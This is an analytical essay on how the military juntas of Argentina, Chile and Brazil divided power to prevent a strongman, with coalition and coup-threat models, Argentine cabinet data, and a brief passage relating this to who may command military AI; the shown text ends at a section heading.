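# Military Juntas That Divided Rule to Block a Strongman, and What They Suggest for Military AI

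## What juntas are and how three of them shared rule

A junta is a committee of military commanders that holds supreme state power, usually after a coup d'état. The Spanish word means "committee" or "meeting", and its political use goes back to the bodies that organised Spanish resistance to Napoleon in 1808. Military governments ruled much of South America from the 1960s to the 1980s. In three of them, Argentina (1976–83), Chile (1973–90) and Brazil (1964–85), the officers in charge adopted rules that made it harder for any one of them to rule alone. The rules and their results differed a good deal between the three countries. All three regimes tortured and killed people while the rules were in force.

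A service, or service branch, is the army, the navy or the air force. In Chile the national police, the Carabineros, also held a junta seat. A commander-in-chief in these regimes headed one service, whereas in the United States the title belongs to the president as head of all the armed forces. In a junta of three commanders-in-chief, each member therefore commanded a separate force.

A strongman is an officer whom the other commanders can no longer outvote, replace or restrain. A general can hold the title of president without being a strongman. In *Military Rule*, a review of political science research on the subject, Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014) reserve the term "military regime" for rule by a group of officers who can limit the dictator. They contrast it with one-man rule such as Idi Amin's in Uganda, where Amin had many other officers murdered. They regard the officer corps' ability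 to enforce term limits and manage the succession as the strongest sign that other officers still have power.

Personalization is the shift of power from a group of commanders to one of them. Its degree can rise or fall during one man's time in office. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, in *Personalism in Dictatorships*, trace it through eight observable signs. Four concern armed force: the leader personally controls the security apparatus, promotes loyal officers or retires the others, creates his own guard or paramilitary unit, and imprisons or kills rival officers without a fair trial. The other four concern civilian power: he makes office depend on personal loyalty, founds a new party, controls appointments to the party's executive committee, and turns that committee into a rubber stamp or does without one.

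### The problem after the coup

Officers who seize power together need someone to head the government, and the man they choose gains powers that the others lack. As president, he hands out offices. If he also keeps his command, he decides which officers to promote and which to retire. Augusto Pinochet stayed on active duty throughout his rule in Chile and had a highly loyal army within a few years, according to Geddes and colleagues. If the secret police answer to him, he can watch and threaten the men who put him in office. A civilian party gives him supporters who are not soldiers and lets him play one faction off against another.

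The leader also has reason to fear his colleagues, since any officer who controls a few hundred troops could in principle oust him. He therefore offers them a share of the spoils and of policy, and they promise not to overthrow him. No court can enforce either promise. The leader can make his more believable by retiring from active duty, which weakens his control over other officers' careers, and by letting others run ministries and the security services. His colleagues' promise is credible only if their subordinates obey them, which commanders cannot guarantee when ethnic or personal rivalries split the army.

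According to Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's account of the existing research, the leader keeps his side of the bargain mainly because his colleagues might otherwise remove him in a coup. The leader can personalize power once that threat stops being credible, for example just after a coup has failed. On this view, a written rule does little unless the commanders can act together when someone breaks it. The three regimes are useful cases because each had rules and put a different obstacle in the way of a would-be strongman.

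### Three designs

In Argentina the commanders placed themselves above the president. On 24 March 1976 the heads of the army, navy and air force (Jorge Rafael Videla, Emilio Massera and Orlando Agosti) signed an act that made them a junta with "the political power of the Republic". The Junta Militar's *Documentos Basicos* contains the act and a statement of aims in which the three men put the national interest above any faction or *personalismo*. They dissolved Congress and removed the Supreme Court. The statute that followed made the junta the supreme organ of the nation, according to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report on the Situation of Human Rights in Argentina* (1980). The junta commanded the armed forces, appointed the president, and could dismiss him for "reasons of State". A committee of nine senior officers, three from each service, helped make laws, and the 33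 per cent rule divided state posts equally among the services. The junta then appointed Videla president, so for a time he sat on the body that could dismiss him.

Chile's officers shared power by giving each junta member a veto. The junta of September 1973 had four members: Pinochet for the army, José Toribio Merino for the navy, Gustavo Leigh for the air force and César Mendoza for the Carabineros. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report on the Situation of Human Rights in Chile* (1985) sets out the rules decree by decree. From November 1973 a decree law needed every member's signature, and in June 1974 Decree Law 527 required the junta to decide unanimously. The same decree gave executive power to the junta's president, Pinochet, who took the title of President of the Republic that December. He needed his colleagues' agreement to appoint ministers, ambassadors and senior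 judges, and to organise and distribute the armed forces. The other three could block any new law he wanted, but they could not pass a law removing him from the presidency without his signature. Most earlier accounts hold that Pinochet became a strongman anyway, but Barros argues in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* that he did not.

Brazil's officers divided power over time, with five generals holding the presidency one after another between 1964 and 1985. According to Country Studies, the handbook series of the US Library of Congress, the officers required each general-president to hand over power because they wanted to keep some appearance of constitutional government, partly for the sake of the alliance with Washington. Rivalry inside the army must have mattered too, since hard-liners and moderates fought over several of the successions. The main limit on a president was the end of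 his term. The Fifth Institutional Act of December 1968 gave him dictatorial powers, dissolved Congress and suspended the constitution, so he could come close to personal rule until his term ended. Terms could also be extended, and the first president, Humberto Castelo Branco, had his extended to March 1967.

Brazil's military regime passed the presidency among five army officers and did not divide rule equally among the services, though accounts sometimes blur it with its neighbours. *From Disorder to Growth and Back* (Alston, Melo and colleagues, 2016) describes the regime as an "institutionalized collective junta" in which factions within the military alternated in power. They did alternate, but "junta" is misleading because the factions were currents of opinion, not branches of the armed forces: moderates, hard-liners, believers in state-led industry, and senior officers concerned above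 all with the unity and interests of the military. The three services governed together for only two months, after illness disabled President Artur da Costa e Silva in August 1969 and the ministers of the army, navy and air force shut out the civilian vice-president. Officers of all three services then consulted on a successor and chose another army general, Emílio Garrastazu Médici.

| Country | Dates of the regime | Heads of state | How it ended |
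|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 24 March 1976 to 10 December 1983 | Videla (1976–81), Roberto Viola (1981), Leopoldo Galtieri (1981–82), Reynaldo Bignone (1982–83) | Defeat by Britain in the Falklands/Malvinas war of 1982, then elections and a handover to Raúl Alfonsín |
| Chile | 11 September 1973 to 11 March 1990 | Pinochet throughout | Pinochet lost the plebiscite of 5 October 1988; an elected president took office in 1990 |
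| Brazil | April 1964 to March 1985 | Castelo Branco (1964–67), Costa e Silva (1967–69), three-minister junta (August to October 1969), Médici (1969–74), Ernesto Geisel (1974–79), João Figueiredo (1979–85) | An electoral college chose a civilian, Tancredo Neves, in January 1985; he fell ill before his inauguration and his running mate, José Sarney, took office |

The Argentine entry leaves out officers who stood in as president for a few weeks or less.

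### Three tests of survival

It is easy to say that power-sharing "survived" in one of these countries and to mean any of three different things.

1. No strongman emerged. The other commanders could still outvote, replace or restrain the man at the top.
2. The commanders kept the sharing rules. They went on filling posts, passing laws and changing presidents in the way they had agreed, including when this was inconvenient.
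3. The regime lasted.

Turnover of presidents, length of rule and equality among the services can give different answers about whether a junta succeeded in sharing power. Argentina had four presidents in under eight years, which suggests that nobody had escaped control, but its regime was the shortest of the three. Chile's lasted sixteen and a half years with one man as head of state throughout, and its length could equally be a sign that the sharing had failed. Brazil's lasted about twenty-one years and changed presidents repeatedly, but anyone looking only for equal shares among the services would find hardly any sharing to test.

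A regime may pass the first test for reasons unrelated to its rules, such as a leader who was ill or cautious, or rivals who were strong. The absence of a strongman therefore does not by itself show that a charter worked. A short-lived regime is also hard to interpret under the third test. Officers care about the unity of their forces, and Geddes and colleagues find that military regimes facing an economic crisis or active popular opposition often negotiate a return to the barracks. A regime may therefore have ended early because its commanders preferred leaving power to splitting their forces, and an early end was better than a late one for the people they ruled.

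### The human cost

None of the three tests measures what these governments did to their citizens. In Argentina, state forces illegally detained, tortured and killed thousands of people between about 1976 and 1979, under a plan that the junta and the military commands had devised. The new elected president ordered the commanders' prosecution on the basis of that finding, in the Boletín Oficial's *Orden presidencial de procesar a las juntas militares* (1983). In Chile, what Barros calls "massive repression" followed the coup, and the courts failed to protect individuals from it. Some regional commanders killed many civilians they took for leftists, sometimes after a perfunctory military trial, while others treated prisoners humanely. According to Geddes and colleagues, who draw on Pablo Policzer's study of the Chilean repression, these disagreements threatened the unity of the officer corps,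 and the junta responded by putting a centralised security service in charge of repression. In Brazil, the agencies of repression multiplied under Médici, and Country Studies records torture, "disappearings", arrests and censorship. There is little sign in these cases that sharing power, which protected commanders from one another, protected anyone else.

### Why the question arises for military AI

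Coups and the rule that follows them have always needed many people's obedience, and soldiers sometimes refuse. The Serbian military's unwillingness to fire on protesters helped to bring down Slobodan Milošević in 2000, and Geddes and colleagues think it arguable that Egypt's officers removed Hosni Mubarak in 2011 because they too faced a choice about whether to fire. Military rulers often give repression to specialised agencies because they do not trust regular troops to carry it out. Bargains inside a junta also depended on the possibility of disobedience, since each commander had influence only because armed men would follow him and might not follow the president. If machines did the work of soldiers, guards and police, and obeyed whoever held the controls, a would-be strongman might have fewer people to persuade, and his colleagues might have no force of their own with which to stop him.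 It would then matter a great deal who could give the machines orders, and whether one person could do it alone. Juntas faced an older form of this problem with human troops, and there is a record of how they tried to solve it.

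## Formal models of power-sharing among armed partners

When two members of a junta consider expelling the third, each has to consider what the other will do next, because the weaker of the two may be removing the only colleague who could have protected him. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin modeled this calculation mathematically in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006) and published a revised version, *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, in 2008. The model gives one reason why commanders who distrust each other might still share power, which is that each expects to be expelled next if a colleague is removed.

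### The coalition model

Every member of the ruling group has a weight that measures their power, which might stand for troops, guns or followers. The weight of a subgroup is the sum of its members' weights. A subgroup can expel everyone else if it holds more than a share α of the total weight, where α is at least one half and less than one. At α = 1/2 a bare majority of power is enough, and a higher α requires a larger margin.

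In each round of the game, a randomly chosen member proposes a subgroup to rule. The people in that subgroup vote, and everyone outside it counts as opposed. If those in favour hold more than α of the total weight, the outsiders lose their power for good and the survivors play again among themselves. If the proposal fails, another randomly chosen member makes one. Expulsions stop when the remaining members prefer to keep the group they have. They then divide the spoils in proportion to their weights, so each member wants the final group to have as little total weight as possible, provided that he is in it.

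Members look ahead and don't vote for a group that will later expel them. Acemoglu and colleagues build this foresight into their definition of a self-enforcing coalition. A group is self-enforcing if no subgroup strong enough to expel the rest is itself self-enforcing. Because the definition refers to itself, it is applied to the smallest groups first. A man ruling alone is self-enforcing, since there is nobody left to remove him. A pair is self-enforcing unless one partner holds more than α of the pair's weight. A trio is self-enforcing if no single member and no self-enforcing pair is strong enough to expel the rest.

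If three commanders have weights 3, 4 and 5 and α is 1/2, a subgroup needs more than 6 of the total weight of 12 to expel the rest.

- No commander has more than 6, so nobody can rule alone from the start.
- The commanders with 3 and 4 have 7 together and could expel the third. The commander with 4 would then hold more than half of 7 and could expel his partner.
- The commanders with 3 and 5 have 8 together, and the one with 5 would then expel the one with 3.
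- The commanders with 4 and 5 have 9 together, and the one with 5 would again expel his partner.

Any two of the three men are strong enough to remove the third, but the stronger of the two would then remove the weaker. The weaker man in each pair therefore refuses to take part, and all three stay in power. This works even if they don't like or trust one another.

The result changes when weights are exactly equal. Two partners with equal weights are safe from each other at α = 1/2, because neither has more than half. A trio of commanders with 5 each is therefore not self-enforcing. Any two of them can expel the third and then be safe from each other, and the model does not determine which two. This is why Acemoglu and colleagues say that two-person coalitions are "generically" not self-enforcing, meaning that the claim holds except where weights match exactly. Weights of 5, 5.01 and 5.02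 would again make a stable trio. If an equal division of posts had meant an exactly equal division of power, Argentina's 33 per cent rule would have counted against the junta's survival.

The model is hard to believe as a description of officers because it treats a commander with 50.1 per cent of the force as certain to win. Real commanders cannot measure each other's strength so finely, and would expect a fight between near-equals to be risky for both. One way to allow for that risk is to raise α, so that the stronger partner needs a clear margin. But this makes the trio of 3, 4 and 5 unstable. At α = 2/3, the commander with 5 cannot expel the commander with 4, because he holds only 55.6 per cent of their combined force. Since the higher threshold protects these two from each other, they can safely use their 75 per cent of the total force to expel the third, and they do.

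A commander can also be expelled because he is too strong. Suppose a fourth commander with a weight of 10 joins the original three, and α is again 1/2. He is twice as strong as the next strongest, but he does not have more than half of the total weight of 22. He would hold more than half the weight of any pair or trio he joined, so nobody can safely join him. The other three have 12 together and, as before, none of them can dominate the rest, so they expel him. If his weight had been 13, he would have ruled alone. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* gives general conditions under which the most powerful people are left out.

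Experiments give the idea some support. *Too Big to Prevail* studies games in which players form a coalition first and settle the actual split of the prize afterwards, so that some can demand a new division once the coalition exists. It predicted that a player could suffer from being "too strong", and the experimental results matched the prediction. Because players in an experiment risk losing a prize, while a general who misjudges his colleagues can lose his life, the result shows that people can follow this reasoning but not that juntas do.

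Acemoglu and colleagues predict from the model that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two. The prediction is probably right, but that is weak evidence for the model, because many countries have an army, a navy and an air force, and a committee of their heads has three members regardless of what those members fear. Juntas with more or fewer seats than the country has services would provide better evidence. Chile's junta had four seats, and in the model four commanders of nearly equal power would not be stable at α = 1/2, because any three of them could expel the fourth and remain stable. Testing the model on Chile would first require an estimate of how much power each commander had.

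### Argentina's three services as an illustration

Acemoglu and colleagues did not apply their model to Argentina. The calculations that follow only illustrate how it works with real numbers, using headcount as the measure of power. *Los efectos del poder tripartito* (Canelo, 2012) gives the average number of military personnel for 1977–79 as 154,262: 96,550 in the army, 39,000 in the navy and 18,712 in the air force.

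At α = 1/2 the army, with 62.6 per cent of the total, could expel both the navy and the air force on its own. At α = 2/3 it would need help from one of them. If it joined the navy to expel the air force, it would hold 71.2 per cent of what remained. If it joined the air force to expel the navy, it would hold 83.8 per cent. Either share is above two-thirds, so the army could then expel its remaining partner, and neither smaller service has reason to help it. The navy and the air force have only 37.4 per cent between them and cannot expel the army; the coalition of all three is therefore stable.

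This answer depends heavily on the share needed for an expulsion and the measure of power chosen. Canelo, citing a study by Marta Castiglione, also reports that the army held 52.5 per cent of the military's posts in the upper levels of public administration, the navy 28.2 per cent and the air force 19.3 per cent. The table applies the model to both sets of figures.

| Share of power needed to expel the rest (α) | Power measured by personnel | Power measured by upper posts |
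|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | Army rules alone | Army rules alone |
| 60 per cent | Army rules alone | All three stay |
| 66.7 per cent | All three stay | Army and navy expel the air force |
| 75 per cent | Army and navy expel the air force | Army and navy expel the air force |
| 90 per cent | All three stay | All three stay |

Nobody has observed α for Buenos Aires in 1976. It measures force and is separate from the junta's voting rules, which gave each commander one vote and required a majority for most decisions. Because α is free to vary, someone could make the model fit almost any outcome after the event. The survival of Argentina's three-service junta is therefore consistent with the model but does not confirm it.

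Headcount is a poor measure of power. A regiment of tanks near the capital matters more in a coup than a much larger garrison in a remote province. Headcount also leaves out ships, aircraft and intelligence files, and whether the men would obey an order to move against another service. Canelo lists advantages of the army that personnel figures leave out, including its control of more territory and population and its longer experience of government. The division of posts is also a flawed measure, because the services bargained over those posts, so their shares are partly a result of their relative power and partly a source of it.

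Treating the army as one player may be the model's bigger mistake. The army contained a "hard" faction, and Canelo writes that Videla's government created a planning ministry in September 1976 partly to give that faction more power in return for its "advances" in repression. The government would not have needed to make this concession if the army had acted as one. Suppose, for illustration, that the army's personnel had split two to one between rival factions. The larger faction would have 41.7 per cent of the total and the smaller one 20.9 per cent. At α = 1/2, the smaller faction, the navy and the air force would expel the larger faction, because together they would have 58.3 per cent and none of them would have more than half of that. Two-thirds of the army would then be out of power, whereas the model makes the army sole ruler when it treats it as one player with the same headcount.

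Egorov and Sonin, who developed the coalition model with a third author, are cautious about such models. Their survey of the field, *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (2026), calls game-theoretic models "merely instruments" and warns against mistaking them for descriptions of actual dictatorships. It also cites research by Newson and Trebbi, who think the image of a winner-take-all struggle is misleading and that many such regimes rest on a balance between factions that cannot defeat each other. The coalition model shows how that balance could last among men who would each prefer to rule alone. But it assumes that members' weights add up neatly, that expulsion carries no penalty, and that an expelled member disappears from the game. The last assumption is unrealistic for a junta, since an air force that loses its seat still has its aircraft.

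### Power grabs and the threat of a coup

In the coalition model, each member's weight is fixed and known to all the others. But a president's weight can grow with the powers of his office, and this growth is central to Svolik's model in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009). There, as in the bargain that follows a coup, the allies' main way to deter the leader is to threaten another coup.

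The allies see the dictator's moves late and unclearly. A series of transfers in the officer corps could be routine or the start of a purge. If the allies wait for proof, he may have become too strong to remove, but if they act on suspicion, they risk their lives over something that may have been innocent. Each unpunished power grab also makes the next one safer for the dictator, because a coup against a stronger dictator is less likely to succeed.

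Svolik calls the resulting regime a contested dictatorship if the allies can still credibly threaten to remove the leader, and an established dictatorship if he has gathered so much power that they cannot. In a junta, an established dictator would be a strongman.

A small calculation, much simpler than Svolik's own model, shows how detection and punishment work together. Suppose that a successful grab is worth 1 to the leader and that losing office in a coup would cost him 4. Let p be the chance that his colleagues notice the grab in time, and q the chance that a coup succeeds if they launch one. Assume that they always launch one when they notice. The grab is then a bad bet for him if

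p × q × 4 > (1 − p × q) × 1,

which is true whenever p × q is above 0.2.

If a would-be strongman's colleagues notice half of his power grabs (p = 0.5) and half of their coups against him would succeed (q = 0.5), p × q is 0.25 and he holds back. If he then gets away with promoting a few loyal officers, q falls to 0.3, the product drops to 0.15, and further grabs become worthwhile. Better information can deter him again, since the product rises to 0.24 if his colleagues notice 80 per cent of grabs. But information cannot make up for a lack of force. Once q has fallen to 0.15, a grab is worthwhile even if his colleagues notice every one.

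The threat of a coup is real in many dictatorships. By Svolik's count, as Egorov and Sonin report it, coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. This supports the premise that leaders have reason to fear their allies, but it is less useful for judging whether that fear restrained a particular president. When deterrence works, the leader doesn't try to seize more power and his allies don't stage a coup, so the archive may record only routine meetings, just as it would if the president had no such ambition. Egorov and Sonin similarly write that unfulfilled threats can matter as much as the events that took place. To show that a threat restrained a leader, a historian would need evidence that he backed down, or that colleagues told him what would happen if he did not.

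Svolik's model also sets the dictator against the ruling coalition as a whole, so it does little to explain whether an admiral and an air force general could agree to move against an army president. The coalition model covers such alliances but leaves out secrecy and the gradual growth of one man's power. A junta faces both problems. Its members must notice what the president is doing, and each must then be willing to act with the others despite what they might do to him later.

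### How meetings and fixed rules could help

If a coup is the only real sanction against a leader, it is puzzling that officers bother with charters, committees and terms of office. Boix and Svolik (2013) argue in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government* that parties, legislatures and advisory councils help dictatorships survive by easing two problems that secrecy causes between the leader and his allies. The allies cannot easily monitor him, and he cannot easily convince them that he is keeping his word.

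Regular meetings help with both. When a president has to bring appointments and budgets to a joint meeting every week, his colleagues can compare what he tells them with what their own officers report. This makes concealment harder, and a cancelled meeting is itself a warning. The leader may accept such a body because it also protects him. If his allies can check that a bad year wasn't the result of him taking their share, they are less likely to launch a coup by mistake.

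Fixed rules work slightly differently, by making violations easy for everyone to see. Colleagues may argue for months about whether a president has become too powerful, but they can quickly agree that a commander has stayed past the end of his term. Each of them also knows that the others have seen the violation, which makes it easier to act together. Argentina's charter limited junta members to three-year terms and required all three commanders or their representatives to be present for the junta to meet.

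Boix and Svolik expect institutions to be ineffective or break down without a credible threat of rebellion. In the sum above, councils raise p but do little to raise q. They can even help the leader, because a president who controls the agenda and the secret police may learn more about his colleagues at the weekly meeting than they learn about him.

The same argument implies that the effect of councils is hard to measure. Officers whose forces are evenly matched are more likely to insist on a council, but they would also be harder to push aside with or without one. If regimes with councils last longer, the cause could be the council, the balance of force behind it, or both. Comparisons between countries cannot easily separate these causes, although statistical tests can narrow the possibilities. Evidence from inside a single regime is better suited to the question because it can show whether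 a president obeyed a rule when doing so was against his interests, and whether he kept obeying it after his colleagues could no longer force him to.

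## How Argentina's charter split the offices of state

The commanders who seized power in Argentina in March 1976 wanted to avoid repeating the military regime that followed the 1966 coup. Before that coup, their predecessors had agreed that the junta would only choose the president, amend the regime's statute and fill the presidency if it fell vacant. Their president, General Juan Carlos Onganía, held both executive and legislative power, limited only by the law and the constitutional texts in force. He fell in 1970, and fellow officers overthrew his successor, General Roberto Levingston, after nine months. Alejandro Lanusse, the army's commander-in-chief, then took the presidency while keeping his seat on the junta. Argentina's defence ministry has published minutes from 1971 to 1973 of junta meetings held "en función de gobierno" (as the government).

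According to Canelo, the officers learned from Onganía how corrosive it could be for a president to outrank the junta. His rank was only part of the reason he fell. In May 1969 workers and students rose against the regime in the industrial city of Córdoba (the Cordobazo), and Onganía replaced nearly all his ministers. Pedrosa Lyra and Feliú Ribeiro (2026), in *Ministerial Instability and Autocratic Regimes*, put much of the blame on his attempt to govern with rival civilian groups, among them industrialists, union leaders and Catholic associations. A president who answered to a junta could have made the same mistake, but the officers of 1976 could at least change the president's powers by writing new rules.

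### The voting rules

The commanders signed four copies of the Junta Militar's founding act, one for the presidency and one for each service's headquarters. The voting rules came later, in the Statute for the Process of National Reorganization and its regulations, which the official gazette published on 31 March 1976. The rules Canelo quotes set three-year terms for the junta and required all three commanders for a quorum. Choosing or removing the president took a unanimous vote, while a majority was enough for most other decisions. The president had to be a senior officer who had retired from active service, and he could not sit on the junta. Officers called such a president the "fourth man" because he stood outside the three commanders.

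On most questions, the navy and air force could together outvote the much larger army. But as written, the quorum rule let a commander who expected to lose stop the meeting by staying away and sending no one in his place.

The unanimity rule prevented two services from imposing a president on the third, but it also protected any president who kept one ally on the junta. Videla was even better protected at first, because he broke the fourth-man rule by keeping his command and his junta seat. As with Pinochet, his colleagues could not lawfully remove him without his own vote while he held that seat.

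The junta kept the power to make war and to declare a state of siege. It also appointed and removed the Supreme Court's judges, the attorney general and the members of the CAL, the nine-officer body that reviewed bills. The president's many powers included making laws, appointing lower-court judges and provincial governors, and setting the number and duties of ministers. This division left much room for dispute. In a later volume of junta minutes, the Ministerio de Defensa lists relations between the junta and the executive, and a review of the whole scheme of power, among the commanders' concerns.

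No outside body could settle these arguments. According to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, the junta had taken over the power to make constitutional rules. The 1853 Constitution applied only where it did not conflict with the new regime's provisions and objectives. The three men the charter restrained could therefore rewrite it, and they chose the judges who might have interpreted it. In 1982, after the navy and air force left the government, a new Statute gave the army's commander-in-chief sole power to appoint and remove the president.

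### How far the thirds went

The services applied the 33 per cent rule strictly in the bodies at the top, and much less strictly further down.

| What the services divided | Army | Navy | Air force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junta seats | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CAL seats | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ministries held by officers, March 1976 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Provinces and equivalent territories, 1976 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Upper posts in public administration | 52.5% | 28.2% | 19.3% |

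The navy's six territories were five provinces and Tierra del Fuego, and the air force's were five provinces and the city of Buenos Aires. Castiglione's count of upper posts covers the central administration, the provinces, decentralised agencies, state companies and social security. The army's share of these posts was well above a third but below its share of personnel. The air force held more posts at every level than its size would suggest.

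Officers also took over broadcasters, trade unions, employers' associations, union health funds and the boards of companies under state administration. The services divided most of these equally, but the army had more of the company boards. García Holgado writes in *Construyendo instituciones autoritarias*, a thesis comparing Argentina with Chile, that the armed forces and the state practically overlapped, whereas under Onganía the armed forces had no central institutional role in government.

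The services also shared the work of state terrorism, which they organized into zones and subzones based on the army's corps areas. The army had the main operational responsibility, and the navy and air force supported it with their own units.

The army kept the presidency throughout. The office came with the General Secretariat of the Presidency, which coordinated the ministries, and the state intelligence secretariat. Army officers held both almost without interruption. These were only two posts among hundreds, but together they let the army see what the rest of the government was doing.

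### Why Interior and Labour mattered most

Of the eight ministries in March 1976, the army took Interior and Labour, the navy took Foreign Affairs and Social Welfare, and the air force took Defence and Justice. The officers gave the other two to civilians, balancing them by ideology. José Alfredo Martínez de Hoz, a free-market liberal, received Economy, and Ricardo Bruera, a nationalist, received Education.

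The Interior Ministry dealt with the political parties, and the Labour Ministry with the unions. After the coup, parties and unions were the civilian organisations most able to mobilise people against the regime. Both ministries also helped to maintain internal order. The interior minister stood in for the president if he was absent or the office fell vacant. Two generals, Horacio Liendo in 1981 and Alfredo Saint Jean in 1982, served briefly as acting president while they held the post. Every president gave Interior to a general he trusted personally, and it was the only ministry the military never gave to a civilian.

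Canelo judges how much the officers valued a ministry by who staffed its upper levels. She takes a high proportion of officers as a sign that the ministry mattered to the armed forces, and a high proportion on active service as a sign that they wanted to control it closely. At Labour, 83.3 per cent of senior staff in 1976 were military, and active officers had a 50 per cent share. At Education, 96.8 per cent were civilians. Defence had the highest proportion of retired officers in the central administration, 47 per cent, and few people wanted the ministry. By this measure, the air force received one unattractive ministry, Defence, and one valuable one, Justice. From Justice it could dismantle the independence of the courts, which removed an obstacle to state terrorism.

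The navy's ministries were more valuable than they may seem. Foreign Affairs handled the Carter administration's criticism over human rights and a border dispute that nearly led to war with Chile. Social Welfare gave the navy direct contact with poorer Argentines. Juan Perón had built his career from a government labour and welfare office in the 1940s, and Canelo thinks Admiral Massera hoped to do something similar.

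### Checks inside the ministries

Each ministry had three military delegates, one from each service, even when a single service held the ministry. A general at Labour therefore worked alongside a naval delegate and an air force delegate. Under the rules, the president appointed these delegates, so they could watch a ministry for him as well as for their commanders.

The commanders expected ministers to divide the jobs beneath them among the services too. At a junta meeting in 1976, according to minutes cited by Pedrosa Lyra and Feliú Ribeiro, the air force commander set out criteria for choosing the next minister of health, whose ministry belonged to the navy. One was that the minister choose collaborators from each service.

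The most closely watched minister was a civilian, Martínez de Hoz. Three "liaison officers" could veto his ministry's decisions, and he also faced the junta, the CAL, the General Secretariat and regular assemblies of senior officers. Canelo writes that distrust governed his job as trust governed the Interior minister's. He still kept his post for five years and carried out a large part of his programme, so either the officers used these vetoes sparingly or he had enough support from Videla to survive them.

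Accounts differ somewhat on what such arrangements did to the chain of command. The political scientist Craig Arceneaux described the government as "three near equal pyramids", each headed by a commander-in-chief and extending separately down into the state. In that picture, a rear admiral running a ministry answered to the navy before he answered to the president. The delegates were supposed to connect the pyramids, but they could also have given each service another place to pursue its own interests. Canelo calls the result in the cabinet "balkanization".

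### The cabinet from 1976 to 1982

The numbers in the table come from Canelo's lists of ministers.

| Cabinet | Ministries | Army | Navy | Air force | Civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videla, March 1976 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Videla, with Planning added | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Videla, October 1978 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Viola, March 1981 | 13 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Galtieri, December 1981 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
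| Bignone, 1982 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The equal split lasted about six months. In September 1976 Law 21.431 created the Planning ministry, which Videla gave to General Ramón Díaz Bessone of the army's hard-line faction. His main task was to write a "National Project" for a new political system that would make the regime's changes irreversible. His ministry had two secretariats, nine undersecretariats and an expected staff of 600, while Martínez de Hoz was promising to shrink the state. Díaz Bessone then sought a planning law that, in the executive's view, would have let his ministry intrude on other ministries' responsibilities. According to the newspaper *La Nación*, the bill reached the presidency without the economy minister's signature, and the executive blocked it. Díaz Bessone resigned on 30 December 1977. In October 1978 Videla reduced the ministry to a secretariat of the presidency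 under an air force brigadier.

The army lost its extra ministry, Planning, seemingly because the ministry threatened the economy minister and much of the rest of the government. Canelo does not suggest that the navy and air force used the 33 per cent rule to take it away.

In the reshuffle of October 1978, only the ministers of Interior, Labour and Economy kept their posts. The navy had to exchange Foreign Affairs for Defence about a month after Massera retired from the junta, and Canelo sees this as one of the ways his ambition hurt the navy. The air force dropped from two ministries to one but gained Foreign Affairs, and a civilian took Justice.

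Roberto Viola became president in March 1981, during an economic crisis and with little support in the army. He raised the number of ministries to thirteen and put civilians in seven of them, including opponents of Martínez de Hoz and men chosen to represent farming and industry. He also named members of civilian parties as governors of several provinces, among them Jujuy, San Juan and Catamarca, so the original division of the provinces among the services was also breaking down. Leopoldo Galtieri, who replaced him in December, promised austerity and cut the number of ministries to ten. The army kept Interior, the navy kept what was now called Social Action, and the air force kept Labour.

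Reynaldo Bignone became president after the defeat in the Falklands/Malvinas. The navy and air force had withdrawn from the government in protest because the army insisted on choosing him. He told party leaders that he was unsure whether to appoint a general or a civilian as interior minister. He said a civilian would speak their language, but a general would dispel any suspicion of a trick over the coming transition. He chose a general, Llamil Reston, and gave every other ministry to civilians.

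The services twice returned to holding equal numbers of ministries, in March and December 1981, but by then they were dividing much less of the cabinet. Officers had six of eight ministries in 1976, six of thirteen under Viola and three of ten under Galtieri. The junta had planned some of this. Minutes and papers from 1978 and 1979 refer to "gradualism", a slow increase in the number of civilians who accepted the regime's doctrine. Canelo gives more weight to need, since the military handed over the most posts when its support was lowest. This explanation fits the dates better than a gradual plan does.

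### Did the split make ministers insecure?

Pedrosa Lyra and Feliú Ribeiro compare how long ministers of economy, education, foreign affairs and health lasted in seven Latin American countries between 1945 and 2020. They use survival curves, which estimate the share of ministers still in office after a given number of months. Argentina is the only one of the seven where ministers lasted longer under democracy than under autocracy, although the gap is fairly narrow. Its 1976–83 regime had twenty ministers in these four posts.

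This is hard to reconcile with Canelo's figures for the whole cabinet. She multiplies the length of a presidency by the number of ministries and divides by the number of ministers who served. By this method, Videla's ministers lasted 30 months on average, compared with 4.5 under Isabel Perón, the civilian president the coup removed, and 17 under Raúl Alfonsín, who was elected in 1983. The averages for Viola and Galtieri were about seven and six months, but neither man was president for much longer than that.

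Much of the contradiction disappears when we calculate how long ministers served. The regime lasted about 92 months, so twenty ministers in four portfolios served an average of roughly 18 months each, slightly longer than Alfonsín's ministers. If each of the four presidents had appointed one new minister per portfolio, there would have been sixteen. Changes of president can therefore account for most of the turnover, and Videla's years were stable by Argentine standards.

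Pedrosa Lyra and Feliú Ribeiro attribute the turnover to competition between the military and civilian groups, especially liberals and nationalists. They draw on historical accounts and 280 sets of junta minutes, which the defence ministry released in 2014, and find no direct link to rivalry among the services. In one meeting the navy pressed for the replacement of underperforming governors and ambassadors, but said this should not be taken as a conflict with the army or Videla.

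Their case against service rivalry as an explanation is not convincing. An admiral in a formal meeting with the other commanders had good reason to deny a quarrel even if there was one. Their main example from these years is Law 21.431, but that law created a ministry outside the four portfolios they measured, and the large reshuffle came two years later. They also write that the army had been pressing for more influence than the 33 per cent rule allowed, which sounds much like a dispute over the services' shares. The navy's loss of Foreign Affairs so soon after Massera's retirement also suggests such a dispute. Civilian factions clearly mattered in the fight over Planning, and service rivalry probably did too.

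They also treat the turnover as a sign that the new institutions had failed to bring stability. Ministers' careers may have been unstable, but the commanders wrote the charter mainly to stop a president from gathering power, so they would hardly have counted it a failure if he could not keep his own ministers in place.

### Influence that lists of posts miss

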